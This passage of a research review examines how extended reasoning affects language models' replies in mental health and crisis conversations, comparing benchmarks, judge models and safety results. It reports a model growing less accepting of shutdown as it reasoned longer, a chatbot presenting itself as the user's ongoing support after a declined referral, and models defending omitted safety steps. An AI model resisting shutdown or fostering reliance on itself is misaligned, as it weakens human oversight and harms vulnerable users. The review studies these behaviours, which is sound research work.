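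The researchers also used logic puzzles with many clues. In the shortest traces, the model tended to work through the clues in order, while in the longest it tested one hypothesis after another and second-guessed sound deductions.

Finally, the models answered questions about their own survival, such as how they felt about a plan to unplug them. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek-R1. With no reasoning, Sonnet 4 usually denied having any preference about being turned off. With a 16,384-token reasoning budget, it often described a reluctance to stop helping people but doubted whether the feeling was real. These multiple-choice answers don't establish what the model would do to avoid being turned off.

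Gema and colleagues built their main tasks to expose failures. Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on the ordinary arithmetic benchmarks they tried, and most of their safety questions showed flat or noisy trends. The study therefore shows that extra reasoning can make a model worse, but not how often that happens in real conversations.

### What could go wrong in a crisis conversation

Distraction is the most likely of these failures to recur. Suppose someone writes four paragraphs about a cut in their working hours, a dispute with a landlord and an exam, and mentions in the middle that they plan to end their life. A model that uses every detail might give excellent advice about the landlord but address the suicide plan in only one sentence near the end.

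The comparison is limited, though, because the varieties of apple had no bearing on the count, while the landlord may be part of the reason this person wants to die. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that considering all the available information may be desirable.

A worryingly similar error to the one in the grades task could occur in crisis conversations. People in distress often write about poor sleep and stress, and a model that reasons at length could settle on exhaustion as a plausible explanation and give less weight to a stated plan. Real examples worked in the grades experiment, which is another reason to teach crisis support through annotated conversations, though nobody has shown that they would prevent this particular error.

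The trouble with famous paradoxes could also cause false alarms in sensitive conversations. If someone's long-standing, passing thoughts of death resemble the model's examples of acute crisis, longer reasoning could produce a detailed case for the standard emergency script. The second-guessing in the logic puzzles could cause the opposite error, in which a model decides to ask about suicide and then changes its mind because the question might seem intrusive.

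More effort may also make a model less likely to admit ignorance. Anthropic found that at a higher effort setting, Claude Opus 4.6 gave more correct answers to factual questions, but also so many more incorrect ones that its net score (correct minus incorrect) fell. In a crisis, a wrong answer could be a disconnected phone number. Opus 4.6 often recommended an eating disorder helpline that had been out of service since 2023, although Anthropic doesn't attribute that mistake to reasoning effort.

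The survival questions have the weakest connection to crisis support, because a chatbot would rarely need to discuss being turned off with someone who is suicidal. Still, a model that expresses its own wish to keep helping could encourage a user to rely on it instead of on other people. Nepal and colleagues recorded Claude Opus 5 telling a user who had declined a referral, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. It is unknown whether longer reasoning makes such replies more or less common.

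### Why the direction changes

Reasoning can correct a bad first answer or spoil a good one. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right without reasoning, *c* the share of wrong answers that reasoning corrects, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*

Suppose reasoning corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 9 percentage points. A model that starts at 95% loses about 3, even though the chance of spoiling each right answer is the same. The fruit questions are an extreme case because the model already answers nearly all of them correctly, which leaves reasoning almost nothing to correct.

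The same arithmetic could also explain the results in *PerSo*. Reasoning helped the two larger models with emotion, where they started at 41% or below, and hurt them with belief, where they started above 70%. Emotional cues may well be more ambiguous, but the models also had more errors to correct on emotion than on belief.

Models differ in how well they use extra reasoning. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, ran the same 200 questions at low and high reasoning effort. OpenAI's Sol improved from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Gemini's starting accuracy can't explain its loss, because it had far more wrong answers to correct than Sol did. The effect on Sol also varied by task. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on questions about driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on questions about stress patterns in a loaded material. Each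 task had only ten questions, so the drop could be chance.

Even for one model on one task, the measured effect of longer reasoning can depend on which effort levels a researcher compares. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's score on inferring earlier events was 48 at medium effort, 64 at high, 50 at the next level up and 56 at the maximum. A researcher who compared only medium with maximum would find a gain of 8 points and miss the 14-point drop just above high. A trial of deliberation in crisis support therefore needs to include several effort levels.

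Averages can also hide opposite effects. Extended thinking made Haiku 4.5 safer on Anthropic's standard harmful prompts but less safe on the harder ones, where the harmful intent was less explicit. Yet the model's overall rates of harmless replies were nearly the same, at 98.70% on the standard set and 98.62% on the harder one. The sets also differed in language and in how Anthropic wrote them, so ambiguity may not fully explain the opposite effects.

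The same thing could happen with disclosures. A test might contain 900 explicit disclosures and 100 indirect ones. If reasoning raised the share of good replies from 90% to 93% on the explicit messages but lowered it from 60% to 45% on the indirect ones, the overall score would rise from 87.0% to 88.2%, and the developer might reasonably turn reasoning on. But if half of real users' disclosures were indirect, turning it on would lower the share of good replies they received by 6 points.

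The opposite pattern is just as possible. Reasoning might help most with indirect disclosures, as the results for emotion in *PerSo* suggest, and do little for explicit ones. To find out, a test needs to report results for explicit and indirect disclosures separately and include harmless messages that only sound alarming.

An experiment of this kind also needs to assess the parts of a reply separately, because some have much more room for improvement than others. In the conversations that Nepal and colleagues ran, 99.7% of first replies recommended outside help, so more reasoning could hardly improve that figure. Only 72.6% of first replies asked about the user's safety. After users had declined a referral, just 2.0% of the replies that urged them to seek help asked what was stopping them.

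## Reasoning models tested in mental health conversations

Mental health benchmarks score the replies themselves, and many of the models they cover can reason. But most of these benchmarks produce rankings, and the ranked models usually differ in size, training and developer as well as in how much they reason.

### Reasoning models at the top and near the bottom

In *MindEval*, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) had 12 models act as therapists. Claude Haiku 4.5 played 50 fictional patients, each with a detailed profile and a life story that explained their symptoms of anxiety or depression. Each conversation ran for 20 turns, counting both sides, which takes a person about 20 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged the whole conversation, giving it five scores from 1 to 6.

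No model averaged above 4, but the judge was told that most AI therapy conversations fall between 2 and 4 and that scores of 5 or 6 should be rare. The comparisons between models are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

The four models with the highest average scores were all reasoning models: Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.83), GLM-4.6 (3.76), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.68) and GPT-5 (3.60). They were also the most capable general-purpose systems in the test, and that alone could explain their lead. The other two reasoning models, GPT-oss-120B (2.86) and Qwen3-235B-Thinking (2.82), scored below Gemma 3 4B (3.05), a small model that doesn't reason.

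The Qwen result is the most useful one, because Pombal and colleagues also tested the Instruct version of Qwen3-235B, which answers directly.

| Score (1 to 6) | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.54 | 2.95 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.12 | 3.13 |
| Understanding the patient and adapting to them | 3.44 | 2.99 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.72 | 2.96 |
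| Communication faults typical of AI (higher is better) | 2.59 | 2.08 |
| Average | 3.48 | 2.82 |

The two versions share a developer, architecture and size, so none of these can explain the gap. The comparison is good evidence that the reasoning version of a model can be a worse therapist than the version that answers at once. The largest drop was in professional conduct, which covers faults such as blurring the AI's role, giving medical or legal advice and promising results. The smallest drop was in understanding the patient.

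We can't tell from comparing these two models whether reasoning caused the Thinking version's worse score. Alibaba, Qwen's developer, trained one version to answer directly and the other to reason at length. If the Thinking version's extra training concentrated on mathematics and code, for example, the model may have lost some conversational skill whether or not it reasons before replying. Pombal and colleagues also used each developer's recommended settings where they were available, so the randomness of the replies may have differed too. A researcher could separate these causes by giving the Thinking version an empty reasoning trace, as *SafeChain* did with DeepSeek's models, and repeating the test with the same 50 patients. If the score stayed near 2.82, the training would be the more likely cause.

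Another study, *Reasoning Is Not All You Need* (Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues, 2025), has a design that can't support the conclusion about reasoning its title suggests. It tested OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on conversations with simulated patients who wanted to make sense of their mental health. The patients came from 181 case studies in US medical exam questions. On patient-centred communication, meaning how well the model conveyed the person's risk, its seriousness and the benefits of acting, o1 averaged 2.55 out of 4 and R1 2.77. The models gave the exact diagnosis about 31% of the time.

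Both are reasoning models, so these scores have no non-reasoning baseline. The abstract of the final version, which Chandra and colleagues published at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, also gives results only for reasoning models. Without a non-reasoning model for comparison, the study can show that reasoning didn't guarantee good communication, but not that it made communication worse.

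The scores also reflect the rest of the system, not just the two models. In the preprint, GPT-4o extracted facts from the patient's messages and filtered out repetitive replies, while o1 or R1 decided when to move to the next stage and wrote the messages. The software then picked at random from the remaining candidate replies. In the information-gathering stage, o1 averaged 7.64 messages and R1 averaged 3.88, so the label "reasoning model" is evidently too broad to predict even how long a system will spend finding out what is wrong.

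Newer rankings have the same problem. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares single replies from 20 models on the 610 mental health conversations that clinicians picked out of OpenAI's general health benchmark. Physicians wrote the benchmark's scoring criteria. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for the lead, with scores from 0.610 to 0.627 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers ran every model at its deployed defaults and warn that they did not match the amount of reasoning across models.

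General improvements in models did not reliably raise these scores. Kimi K3 scored 0.568, well below its predecessor K2.6 at 0.627, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591, compared with 0.620 for Opus 5. The benchmark is a weak guide to crisis support because only 19 of its 610 conversations concern suicide or self-harm. The largest group, with 112 conversations, concerns mental health around pregnancy and birth.

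### Replies to people in crisis

*MindEval* excludes emergencies, including imminent self-harm, threats to others and situations that a therapist would have to report. Pombal and colleagues first tried a separate score for crisis management, but it barely distinguished the models, which either replied in consistently safe ways or refused to engage, sometimes because of developer restrictions. The gap between the two Qwen versions therefore concerns everyday therapeutic skill. It could be larger, smaller or reversed when a patient discloses a suicide plan.

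*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested how models respond to crises. The study used 2,046 messages from 12 public datasets of counselling transcripts, support forums and synthetic conversations. Five models answered each message three times, with no system prompt and no earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini sorted the messages into six types of crisis or none, then scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that the study's psychologists and practitioners helped write.

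DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4 Fast can reason, but the researchers ran both in non-reasoning modes. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout are not reasoning models. GPT-5-nano, run at its default settings, was therefore the only model likely to have reasoned before replying.

| Model | Reasoning | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | Default | 0.26% | 1.2% at most |
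| GPT-4o-mini | None | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Off | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | None | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Off | 2.79% | 17.51% |

In response to messages about suicidal thoughts, 0.35% of GPT-5-nano's replies were harmful, compared with 0.96% of DeepSeek's and 6.40% of Grok's. Harmful rates across all messages were much lower than those for people in danger because 60% of the messages involved no crisis. Rates for the rarer types of crisis are unreliable because they are based on few messages. For example, Grok's 14.04% for risk-taking behaviour represents about eight harmful replies to only 19 messages.

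These results don't establish that GPT-5-nano, the reasoning model, was the safest because it reasoned. DeepSeek averaged 4.92 out of 5 without reasoning, close to GPT-5-nano's 4.94. DeepSeek and Grok both had reasoning switched off, yet the gap between them was almost as wide as any in the table and far larger than GPT-5-nano's lead over DeepSeek. Training, safety policy or something else may have produced that gap. GPT-5-nano also belongs to the first generation of models that OpenAI trained to give safe completions, which is enough to explain its lead over GPT-4o-mini.

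The share of harmful replies also doesn't capture evasion. When people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, GPT-4o-mini often said it was sorry but couldn't provide the help they needed, and suggested a professional. The judge typically gave such replies a 3. Replies in that middle band made up 26.93% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to messages about suicidal thoughts, so the model gave very few harmful replies but still evaded many people in distress. Grok's harmful replies tended to open with a brief caution and then give detailed instructions, so a judge or user who read only the first line could easily mistake them for careful replies.

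All five models did worst when the danger was implicit, as when someone asked a factual question about methods without saying why. They sometimes answered with neutral facts even though they could label the same message as a crisis, so recognizing the crisis wasn't enough to produce a good reply. If reasoning about intent helps at all, it should help most in these cases, but the study can't show whether it does because it didn't compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

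A single reply also can't show whether a model follows up. VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test whose scoring guide contributed to the definition of a good reply, uses 90 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. *K-Bench* points out that VERA-MH covers only suicide risk and models from three providers. Those models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reasoning.

### The same model at different effort levels

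The best evidence on reasoning itself comes from *K-Bench*, which tested 15 models at both baseline and higher reasoning effort. Every configuration was tested with the same 200 simulated patients, 160 of whom faced suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or some combination. *K-Bench* used two system prompts, a plain one ("a helpful assistant") and a therapeutic one that called for reflective listening and brief, focused questions, which gave 30 comparisons between the two effort levels.

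Overall scores on this benchmark are close to the maximum, but combined-risk scores are further below it. The combined-risk score covers clinical judgement and risk exploration, which is whether the model finds out things like how immediate the danger is, what has happened before and what protects the person. Configurations averaged 99.8 out of 100 on clinical judgement and 79.9 on risk exploration. Most of the variation in the combined-risk score therefore comes from how well a model asks about risk.

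Extra reasoning raised the combined-risk score in 9 comparisons and lowered it in 21, for an average change of −0.58 points. The 95% confidence interval was −1.63 to +0.38 with the plain prompt and −1.28 to +0.38 with the therapeutic prompt. These results are consistent with no effect or a small loss, and make an average gain of even one point unlikely for models like these.

Individual models varied more. Seven of the 15 lost points under both prompts, and all seven came from OpenAI or xAI. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash gained under both. The other seven models went up with one prompt and down with the other. Some results at intermediate levels complicate the picture further:

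| Combined-risk score | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 94.12 | 95.51 | 96.02 | 93.39 |
| GPT-5.5, therapeutic prompt | 95.16 | 93.72 | 93.64 | 92.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, plain prompt | 95.04 | – | 94.21 | 93.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain prompt | 87.33 | 90.35 | – | 90.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, therapeutic prompt | 93.41 | 92.39 | – | 91.86 |
| Grok 4.3, plain prompt | 88.05 | 81.86 | – | 83.45 |

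With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 did best at medium reasoning effort, its default, and slightly worse at high effort than with no reasoning. With the therapeutic prompt, it did best with no reasoning.

Instructions helped Claude Haiku 4.5 more than deliberation did. High effort raised its score by 2.9 points under the plain prompt, while the therapeutic prompt raised it by 6.1 points without reasoning. Adding high effort to the therapeutic prompt lowered the score by 1.6 points. Perhaps the prompt and the reasoning corrected many of the same omissions, so the reasoning had less left to improve but could still do just as much damage to the replies. The therapeutic prompt did not help consistently, however. Across 61 comparisons, it changed the combined-risk score by only 0.11 points on average and lowered it in 37.

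With the plain prompt, high-effort reasoning also moved Grok 4.3's two main scores in opposite directions, raising its overall score by 1.5 points and lowering its combined-risk score by 4.6.

Many of these differences are small enough to be chance. The simulated patient responds to whatever the model writes, so two runs of the same case can diverge after the first reply. A model could also lose combined-risk points for asking one question too few, even if it became less likely to say anything harmful. The researchers keep their transcripts private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking what the reasoning models failed to ask.

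OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open benchmark that would make that check possible. The company developed it with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, and it covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else as well as emergencies. Researchers could run one model on it at every effort level, report the results for emergencies separately and read the replies side by side.

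### What simulated patients leave out

The clinicians who worked on *MindEval* found its simulated patients too easy to work with. The patients shared openly and accepted suggestions at once, despite instructions not to agree by default. Some were caricatures, such as a 60-year-old lawyer who dwelt on an old case and sounded ominous in every message. Tighter instructions about style made the patients sound alike.

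A test could miss a benefit of reasoning if its simulated patient discloses suicidal thoughts as soon as the model asks. Many people deny such thoughts at first, then later mention something that doesn't fit the denial. Noticing the conflict requires connecting remarks from different points in the conversation, which reasoning might help with. If the simulated patient answers the first question fully, a model that would have noticed a conflict gets the same score as one that only asks once.

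Researchers have checked how realistic the simulated patients sound, but not in crises, which matter most here. Pombal and colleagues compared their simulated patients with 10 psychologists who pretended to be patients. *K-Bench* compared its simulated messages with 50 real voice conversations between users and a mental health chatbot called Amanda. The two sets overlapped substantially, but the real conversations contained no crises because the original studies had not let users at risk continue. The comparison suggests that the simulated messages express ordinary distress realistically, but it is unknown whether their disclosures of risk are realistic. Transluce, a research organisation that tested 77 model variants in 2026, used anonymised information about real ChatGPT and Claude conversations to make its simulated users more lifelike.

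Most simulated conversations are also short. When Pombal and colleagues doubled theirs to 40 turns, scores fell considerably on all five measures. In *K-Bench*, some conversations with patients who had several problems reached the 20-turn limit before the model got to safety planning. The scoring leaves out items a conversation never reached, which is fair to the model but leaves its handling of them untested.

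Scores from simulated conversations don't reflect the harm a slow reply can do, because a simulated patient always waits for the reply. A person who has just disclosed a crisis may close the app during a long wait.

### Judge models and long replies

A judge model has to agree with clinicians, who often disagree with one another. In *MindEval*, four psychologists rated 20 patients' conversations with each of three models. When two models were compared on the same patient, each pair of psychologists agreed on which had done better in 53% to 76% of cases. The judge model's choice matched an individual psychologist's in 56% to 77%. This is about as often as the psychologists agreed with one another, but chance agreement would be roughly 50%. Small gaps between models are therefore hard to trust, although the gap between the two Qwen versions was large enough to put them in different statistical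 groups.

*K-Bench* reports that its judge, GPT-4o, matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. The two figures don't show that the judge was better than a clinician, because a consensus reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so a good clinician would also agree with it more often than with one colleague.

The judge in *Between Help and Harm* came within one point of the human ratings 84% of the time, while the two human raters came within one point of each other 95% of the time. That measure is too coarse for rare, dangerous replies, because if a human scored a reply 1 and the judge scored it 2, they would count as agreeing, but the reply would not be counted as harmful. Human review of every reply scored 1 or 2 would make the study's rates much more reliable.

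Judges also differ in strictness. Flathers and colleagues used three, and all ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order. But the most lenient, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the models 0.12 points higher on average than the strictest, Claude Haiku 4.5. That difference is larger than the gap between the first- and fifteenth-ranked models, so scores from different judges can't be compared directly.

Some judges may favour their own replies. When Pombal and colleagues replaced Claude with GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-5's rank improved in 72% of conversations. As the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself slightly lower than Claude had. Flathers and colleagues at first found large apparent preferences, but these almost disappeared after they corrected for each judge's strictness.

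Grading that favors long replies is a bigger problem for research on deliberation, because reasoning can make replies longer. Checklists such as HealthBench's can favor long replies even when the judge applies them correctly, although some of HealthBench's criteria deduct points.

The models in *MindEval* wrote more than 10 sentences per turn on average. Pombal and colleagues told them to stay under four sentences and scored the conversations again. The best scores fell and the worst rose, while the average across models went up. This counts against the idea that the judge simply rewards every extra sentence. The judge could still favor longer replies, because a model that has to be brief also chooses different things to say, and better content could have outweighed any penalty for being short.

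The psychologists' comments suggest that brevity helps patients. One psychologist had to reread long turns to piece them together. Another objected when a model offered four options to someone with severe depression and little energy, because so many choices could paralyse the patient. Someone in crisis may have even less capacity to read. If extra reasoning leads a model to cover more possibilities in its reply, a judge could reward the thoroughness while the person reading it stops halfway through. Researchers could test this by having clinicians cut the long replies to their essential content, then asking both the judge and people with experience of crisis to compare the two versions.

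## Recognising risk and replying well are different tasks

A model can identify a crisis and still reply badly, as Arnaiz-Rodriguez found with factual questions about suicide methods. Extra reasoning might help a model judge how much danger a message suggests, or decide what to do about it. If the model already recognises the danger but leaves out the safety question, analysing the message for longer may not improve the reply.

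### Judging how serious the risk is

Chatbots have agreed with experts most closely when the risk was either very low or very high. In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies and found that chatbots consistently failed to tell intermediate levels of risk apart. The strongest evidence came from McBain and colleagues, who asked three chatbots each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times, after experts had sorted the questions by risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. At the three levels in between, the chatbots were not significantly more or less likely to answer directly than they were at very low risk.

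That measure does not separate recognising risk from responding to it. A chatbot that answers medium- and high-risk questions equally often may have misjudged the risk, or may have judged it correctly without adjusting its answer.

Lauderdale and colleagues tested both tasks in another study included in the review. ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the suicide risk of veterans in written cases and recommended treatment. Compared with mental health professionals, they underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. Their treatment plans followed their ratings of long-term risk but not their ratings of immediate risk. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, so a more accurate rating would probably not have changed its advice.

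The models in the review are old, and newer ones have improved most on the easier cases. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes responded poorly to more ambiguous behaviour, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide.

Some research tests only whether a model can predict risk, without asking it to reply to anyone. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (2026) applied off-the-shelf language models to the clinical notes of US veterans. In several clinically relevant contexts, the models did as well as or better than methods that only count words, because they could take a word's surrounding text into account. Such predictions are useful to a clinician deciding whom to contact, but they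 don't show whether a model could reply well to these veterans.

### Recognition in long conversations

Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, also tested recognition alone. They inserted 400 statements, some of which expressed suicidal thoughts, into five real psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones. Each statement came after 0 to 200 turns of conversation. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then judged whether the statement expressed suicidal thoughts.

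The researchers scored the answers with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged statements that really do express suicidal thoughts. Recall is the share of statements expressing suicidal thoughts that the model or clinician flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* is the number of correct flags, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of misses. A perfect score is 1.

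The clinicians averaged 0.86 at detecting suicidal thoughts at both 0 and 200 turns. Every family of models got worse as the conversation grew, including the larger and newer models, though these did better overall. At 200 turns, eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians, and the best models were still better than most of the clinicians at this narrow task.

F1 penalises misses and false alarms equally. Suppose 100 statements express suicidal thoughts. A model that catches all of them and raises 33 false alarms has an F1 of 0.86, and so does a model that misses 25 and raises no false alarms. If a chatbot made the first model's errors, it would ask some unnecessary questions about safety. If it made the second's, it would fail to ask a quarter of the people at risk. A fall in F1 alone can't show whether misses or false alarms are increasing.

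Kalinich and colleagues also tested 12 of the best models at up to 1,500 turns, using conversations with different content. The changes in F1 depended on the content of the conversation as well as its length, and F1 dropped most after adversarial conversations. Restating the instructions then raised F1 by a median of 0.12 in the therapy conversations, recovering a median of 89% of the loss, and by 0.08 in the adversarial conversations, recovering 38%.

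Reminding the models of their task restored most of the performance they had lost in the therapy conversations. This finding may not fully apply to consumer chatbots, because the models in this study had explicit instructions to look for suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that is helping someone write a text message may have no such instruction to repeat. Claude models tend to reason less as a conversation gets longer, so a follow-up study could check whether holding reasoning constant prevents some of the decline.

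Collecting the user's earlier messages in one place may also help. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a chatbot from ByteDance. They wrote messages for eight fictional users whose risk rose over five turns, from vague distress to acute danger, and for four others who became very distressed but were not suicidal.

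Each chatbot received the messages in three formats. In the first, it saw only the latest message. In the second, it saw all the user's messages so far in a fresh conversation and was told to respond to the latest while considering them all. The third was an ordinary conversation that included the chatbot's own replies. Experts decided the latest acceptable turn for recommending suitable real-world help, and raters who did not know which chatbot had written a reply judged whether the chatbot did so by then.

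| Outcome | Latest message only | All messages together | Ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable help recommended in time | 41.7% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Suicide risk explicitly recognised | 65.3% | 84.7% | 70.8% |
| Direct question about safety | 47.9% | 72.9% | 56.2% |
| Suicide risk wrongly identified in non-suicidal users | 11.7% | 21.7% | 18.3% |

The ordinary conversation contained the same disclosures as the collected messages, but the chatbots did only slightly better with it than with the latest message alone. They also recommended suitable help earlier when the messages were collected, doing so by the third turn in 11 of 24 cases, compared with 1 of 24 in ordinary conversations.

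The benefit varied widely between products. Doubao did 87.5 percentage points worse in ordinary conversations than with the collected messages, and Gemini did 37.5 points worse. ChatGPT did 12.5 points better, but that is a difference of one user, because there were eight at-risk users per chatbot.

The chatbots recognised risk better but also raised more false alarms. The measure *d′*, which reflects how well they distinguish suicidal from non-suicidal users regardless of how readily they raise the alarm, is about 1.8 for the collected messages and 1.5 for ordinary conversations. This suggests that the chatbots became somewhat better at telling the users apart and also readier to see risk in all of them. The estimate is rough because there were only four non-suicidal users.

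Liu and colleagues can't say which part of the collected format helped. The format put the evidence side by side, removed the chatbot's earlier replies and told the chatbot to use everything. The instruction resembles a request to think harder, but the chatbot also had an easier text to think about. OpenAI's notes on earlier warning signs in ChatGPT conversations similarly put scattered evidence where the model can use it.

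### From noticing to acting

Recognising a crisis is useful only if the chatbot's reply then addresses it. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI measured how often 25 models' replies did so. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. For each conversation, a model drafted a checklist of 6 to 20 criteria and a clinician revised it heavily, giving more weight to the more important criteria. Three judge models voted on whether the final reply met each criterion. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%.

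Scores varied widely between the parts of a reply. The best score in each row below may come from a different model.

| What the criteria covered | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
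| Offering steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Saying that the chatbot isn't a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Most models avoided harm well but were much worse at offering practical steps. The very low score for disclaimers is less worrying, because the drafting template put a disclaimer criterion into every checklist and the clinicians reduced it to about 5% of the total weight.

To test how well models reply once they recognise a crisis, Rein and colleagues took only the conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising it. In 35.3% of these, the reply missed at least one resource or safety step that the clinicians had specified. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst. When clinicians scored a subset themselves, the overall rate was similar, at 38.0%.

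Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missing step and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, such as a crisis line, a professional or a trusted person. In most of these, the advice was incomplete or too general for the situation. Only 5.5% offered no route to human help, or about 2% of all the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), written for TIME, makes the problem sound worse than it was by summarising the research as showing that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources.

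The scoring also counts some defensible replies as failures. In 21% of the multi-turn conversations in that sample, the model had suggested a route to help earlier but did not repeat it in the final reply. Whether it should have depends on what the user said in between. A user who is now in more danger may need the phone number again, while one who has just explained why they won't call may need a different suggestion.

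Even recognition is hard to score from a reply. The clinicians agreed on only 75.1% of the recognition criteria, the lowest rate for any part of the checklist. Rein and colleagues attribute this to not having told the clinicians whether a reply must name the danger or can show recognition by acting on it. A reply that says "Are you safe right now?" without mentioning suicide could pass or fail depending on the clinician.

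In recognised crises, the longest quarter of replies missed a resource or safety step almost as often as the shortest quarter (33.7% compared with 36.5%). But length did raise overall scores. The top model wrote a median of 747 words per reply, compared with 320 across all models, and fell to seventh place when scores were adjusted for length. If extra reasoning makes replies longer, it might raise the total score through more compassionate or detailed writing without adding the missing safety step.

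Models might leave out these steps because they can't tell a complete reply from an incomplete one. Rein and colleagues tested this possibility by showing pairs of unlabelled replies to 22 models. Both replies in a pair were to the same user. One was the model's own reply, which had failed a criterion, and the other was a clinician-edited reply that met it. The researchers asked the model which reply was better to send. Separately, they showed it the criterion and asked which reply met it.

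For 85.0% of the lost marks, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but had not judged it the better message. Only 4.1% came from criteria the model couldn't apply. The models also often defended their omissions. When the missing item was a resource, 39.4% of their explanations explicitly endorsed leaving it out.

Some of this preference was about style. Models preferred the clinician-edited reply only 10.4% of the time, but they preferred another model's reply that met the same criterion 34.0% of the time. Some of the omissions may also be justified, since the test compared the models' preferences with the clinicians' criteria and did not measure which reply would help a user more.

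If training has led a model to prefer replies without a safety step, longer reasoning could produce a more polished reply that still lacks the step. In a further test, Rein and colleagues selected 300 conversations in which the model had preferred the clinician-edited reply and correctly named what its own was missing. They gave the model its own explanation and asked it to write the reply it would now send. The new reply met the missed criterion 53.2% of the time. A model that reconsiders a draft without first seeing a better one would probably correct fewer omissions.

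In some cases, the model had no chance to deliberate. When Rein and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 through a developer interface, 7.5% of attempts returned an empty final reply. These came after a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 16.8 seconds for real answers, and recurred in the same places on every run, which suggests an automatic filter. The filter was poorly targeted, blocking 34.2% of replies in conversations where the user's distress was escalating but only 0.8% in conversations about planning suicide. The researchers couldn't tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service that relayed the requests, and people using the Claude app may never encounter it. With Claude Fable 5.1, the rate of empty replies fell to 1.7%.

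### A risk label and a written protocol

If models recognise a crisis but omit important steps, instructions about the steps should help more than a warning that the user is at risk. Goel and colleagues tested both on 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, 1,500 social media posts from a self-harm dataset and 243 posts from X that human annotators had marked as self-harm. The eight models replied to every post under four conditions: the post alone, with a risk label, with a protocol that clinicians had helped to write, and with both.

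A classifier labelled the Reddit posts with themes such as loneliness, feeling like a burden and a reduced fear of death. The other posts had a label indicating that human annotators had identified self-harm.

At the crisis level, the highest of the protocol's three, the model had to say plainly that the message was concerning, acknowledge the person's distress, and give the emergency number and the US crisis line. It then had to urge the person to contact someone who could be with them, and end by asking whether they were safe and could reach one of these supports. The reply had to stay under about 150 words and leave out coping exercises and general advice. At every level, the protocol barred the model from promising confidentiality or claiming that it had alerted anyone.

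The table gives the share of replies to the Reddit posts in which the judge model found at least one of 29 risks.

| Model | Post alone | Label | Protocol | Label and protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
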